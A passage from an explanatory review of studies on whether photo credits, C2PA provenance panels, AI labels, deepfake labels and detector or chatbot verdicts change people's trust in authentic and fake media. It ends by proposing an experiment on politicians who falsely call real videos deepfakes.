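Participants who saw the credit were 4.3 percentage points less likely to dismiss the real photograph. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9.5 points to a rise of about 1, so the credit may have had no effect.

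This does not show that content credentials would fail. The credit was a line of text that any forger could type, with no signature for software to check. It named an agency and a photographer but did not state that the picture was a real photograph. Participants answered from memory, after reading the article and deciding whether they wanted the site's newsletter, and some may have missed the credit or drawn no conclusion from it. The question had no "unsure" option, so the 47.2% probably includes many people who were guessing.

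People who thought the photograph was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the publisher's newsletter, even when the photograph was authentic, and they rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy. People who already distrusted the site may have been more inclined to suspect its pictures. Adena and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only the differences in belief that the randomly assigned labels produced. The effect on the site's ratings remained significant, but the estimate for the newsletter was too imprecise to be useful.

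The experiment used only one article, and the researchers chose its subject partly because it was distant enough from British readers to avoid strong personal reactions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to a credit under a picture they dislike.

### Provenance panels in a mock social feed

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing real credentials. Its 595 participants, from the US and UK, saw nine posts in an imitation of Twitter and rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each picture or video to give them reliable information. They then rated the same posts again, now with an icon that opened a panel modelled on C2PA's design, which listed the file's signer and edit history.

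About half of the participants saw only complete records. The others saw a feed in which some records were "incomplete", meaning somebody had edited the file with incompatible software, or "invalid", meaning somebody had tampered with the record. The table shows the average change in trust after the panels appeared. A post is honest if it showed what the accompanying claim stated.

| Record in the panel | Honest posts | Deceptive posts |
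|---|---|---|
| Complete, in a feed with only complete records | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| Complete, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

All the changes except the first were statistically significant. In the feed where every record was complete, the panels exposed some deceptive posts but did not make people trust honest ones more. People trusted honest posts with complete records slightly more when other posts had faulty records, perhaps because the contrast made a complete record look more impressive.

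The rows contain different posts, so they are not strictly comparable. Feng and colleagues also compared reactions to the same post with different records. Marking the record of an authentic news picture as invalid reduced trust by 1.13 points compared with a complete record, and marking another record as incomplete reduced it by 0.48. Showing faulty records elsewhere in the feed had a much smaller effect on posts with complete records, which gained only 0.08 points more than the same posts did in the other feed. Even the small gains may partly come from looking at a post twice, because every group saw the panels before giving second ratings.

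Participants did not treat a gap in the record as neutral, although *incomplete* records often have innocent causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by contrast, describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

Faulty records could therefore cancel the benefit of good ones. If an honest post gains 0.19 points of trust from a complete record and loses 1.14 from an invalid one, credentials would reduce average trust in honest media once more than about one in seven honest posts had an invalid record. Two of the 15 manifests in the IPTC's survey failed their check, which is close to one in seven, but 15 is too few for a reliable estimate.

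Participants rated their own understanding of the panels at 4.11 out of 5 on average, but their comments suggest they understood less than they thought. One asked the researchers to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Another took Adobe's name in the panel to mean that somebody had manipulated the image. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the reliability of a provenance record with the reliability of the picture. Some participants also said they would have missed the icon if the researchers had not shown them a picture of it beforehand.

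In a larger experiment, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, 6,114 people from the audiences of six major news sources in the US, UK and Norway evaluated previews of news articles. Some previews had C2PA labels, at one of three levels of detail. The labels made the images seem more credible and transparent, and increased trust in the source. This more encouraging result suggests that ordinary news readers can respond well to credentials. But people may rate a picture as more credible without changing their minds about whether AI made it, and higher ratings improve discernment only if the ratings of misleading pictures rise less.

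### Disclosing AI can cast doubt on true content

Provenance records also disclose the use of AI. LeeYouk tested a system in which people who post images explain how and why they used AI, and an automatic detector checks for omissions. In one part of the study, 15 viewers looked at nine posts about the US-Iran conflict. Their average credibility ratings out of 5 were 4.27 for an example without AI, 2.33 for a partly generated one and 1.53 for a fully generated one.

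The gap is in the expected direction, but the pictures differed in content and no group saw them without disclosures, so the 4.27 doesn't show that a clean record increased trust in an authentic picture.

In 26 of 135 judgments, viewers were comfortable with the disclosure but gave the picture a low rating for authenticity. That response is sensible for a synthetic image but less helpful for a photograph of a real scene with only minor editing. One post showed a photograph of graves with a disclosure that it had been enhanced with AI. A viewer trusted the post a little less because the editing "seemed inauthentic and unnecessary".

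The study also shows that creators can make mistakes when they write the provenance record themselves. Fifteen creators filled in disclosures for three still images each, and one of them chose "audio cleanup" for all three. Three others supported a disclosure with links to AI conversations about a different image. Software that signs its own edits would avoid mistakes like these.

Labels can also make people doubt true claims. According to Adena and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people were sceptical of headlines labelled "AI-generated" even if the headlines were true or a human had written them. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of UK adults also judged an article less accurate when it had an AI label. It cites other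 experiments in which such labels had no significant effect on credibility.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports an April 2025 survey in which 1,354 participants judged posts that combined AI-generated or human-made images with true or false claims. Labels on AI images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. LeeYouk notes that the labels also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Participants seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

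### Labels that identify real clips

The studies of AI labels mostly tested what happens when people learn that AI was involved. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld and colleagues also labelled authentic clips as real. They showed 204 people about 50 short clips of President Joe Biden, roughly half of them deepfakes, with either "actual video" or "Deepfake" written underneath. Participants later read the statements from the clips and tried to remember each clip's label.

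Participants misremembered 15.8% of the real clips as deepfakes, but only 6.2% of the deepfakes as real. If they forgot the labels of both kinds of clip equally often, a simple explanation is that they forgot about 22% of the labels and guessed "deepfake" in 72% of those cases. Some people may thus come to dismiss a real clip even after seeing it correctly labeled as real.

But the experiment measured memory, and some participants may have remembered a label without believing it. Every clip had a label, so the results cannot show how much the labels helped. Many of the fake statements were outlandish, and participants could have guessed that those clips were deepfakes. In one, Biden says that politicians sometimes have to lie to get elected.

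The study gives some indication of whether partisans resist labels. Democrats, Republicans and independents did not differ significantly in how well they remembered the labels (*p* = 0.21). The title's claim about people who disliked Biden rests mainly on an analysis of the deepfakes, whose labels his admirers remembered somewhat less well. Opinions of Biden did not help predict memory for the labels on real clips. However, a real clip of Biden discussing tax policy is a mild test, since few of his supporters would have a reason to want it to be fake.

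### Verdicts from detectors and chatbots

People often change their minds when software contradicts them. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 UK adults ten images each, for ten seconds per image. Participants judged whether AI had made each image and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the result from Hive, an AI-image detector, and could change their answer. The researchers chose Hive because it had classified all the images correctly, but they warned participants that such tools are not always accurate.

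Participants changed 41% of their answers about realistic-looking images and 34% of their answers about less realistic ones. They had initially failed to recognize 46% of the realistic AI images and 33% of the less realistic ones. The similar figures suggest that many people who disagreed with the detector adopted its answer, although the changed answers include some about images not made by AI.

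Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of changing an answer by 0.82, so someone who was completely certain had about 55% of the odds of someone at the middle of the scale. If the people most determined to reject a recording are also the most certain, credentials could be less likely to change their minds. But confident people may have been right more often, in which case a correct verdict gave them no reason to change.

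The experiment doesn't show how often a correct verdict leads people who doubted an authentic image to accept it, because Farooq and de Vreese did not report changes in judgment separately for real and synthetic images. The images not made by AI were also poor examples of genuine evidence, because the researchers chose pictures that had circulated as disinformation or resembled ones that had.

People's politics can affect which verdicts they accept. For *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines. Some participants saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline's accuracy. Others saw media bias information from Ground News, a company that classifies news by political leaning, either unchanged or with the classifications reversed.

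The Ground News information raised perceived accuracy when a headline suited the participant's politics, but participants discounted the information when the headline did not. ChatGPT's ratings had a more consistent effect. Participants believed headlines more when ChatGPT rated them accurate and less when it rated them inaccurate, whatever their politics. Liberals reacted more strongly than conservatives to a rating of "inaccurate", and the effect of the ratings also depended on whether the headline suited the participant's politics.

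This gives some reason to expect that partisans would accept evidence from a source they regard as neutral. A supporter of the minister might accept a signature from a phone maker more readily than one from a newspaper that has criticized him. But Hoq and colleagues used written headlines, and loyalty alone doesn't explain their results, since both liberals and conservatives rated centrist headlines as more accurate than those from their own side.

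### The experiment that nobody has run

Separate studies using different materials provide some evidence on each of the first five steps between the camera and the viewer's judgment. For the sixth step, the evidence comes from the Biden clips and written headlines, neither of which involved a credential. Young and colleagues explicitly left detailed studies of how users respond to provenance displays for later work.

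Schiff and colleagues and Grohmann and colleagues tested false denials of real videos, but neither study showed participants proof of where a video came from. A pilot by Hameleers and Marquart gives a rough idea of how much credibility a credential would have to restore. A false fact-check that called a real speech a deepfake lowered the speech's credibility by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale, or about 10% of the scale's range. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the largest gain for honest posts was 0.19 points on a five-point scale, or about 5% of the range. If the two measures were comparable, a complete provenance record would undo about half of the damage.

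An experiment that settled the question would show people a damaging video of a politician from their own party or the opposing one, and randomly vary two things:

- **The politician's reply.** He stays silent or calls the video a deepfake.
- **The information about origin.** The video has none, a plain printed credit or a verified credential. Comparing the last two would show whether verification adds anything to naming a source.

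Some of the videos should be deepfakes without credentials. Otherwise, a credential that made people believe every video would look like a success, and researchers could not check whether victims of deepfakes still benefit from truthfully saying that a video is fake. One version of the experiment should show the credential as a small icon in an ordinary feed, and in another the researchers should point out the icon and explain it. If the credential worked only in the second version, the problem would be that people don't notice or understand the icon, which better design might solve.

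Researchers should ask participants separately whether AI made the video, whether the event happened and whether they support the politician. To detect selective suspicion, they should compare how much the credential multiplies the odds that supporters and opponents give to the video being real. Varying which organization signs the credential would help show whether people who resisted it distrusted the technology or the organization.

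Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose about 40% of people dismiss the video after a denial, and a credential lowers this share by 5 percentage points more when the video is welcome than when it is unwelcome. Researchers would need about 12,000 people, each judging one video, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For a difference of 10 points, they would need about 3,000. They could recruit fewer people by showing each person several videos, but participants who heard one politician after another blame deepfakes might stop believing the excuse.
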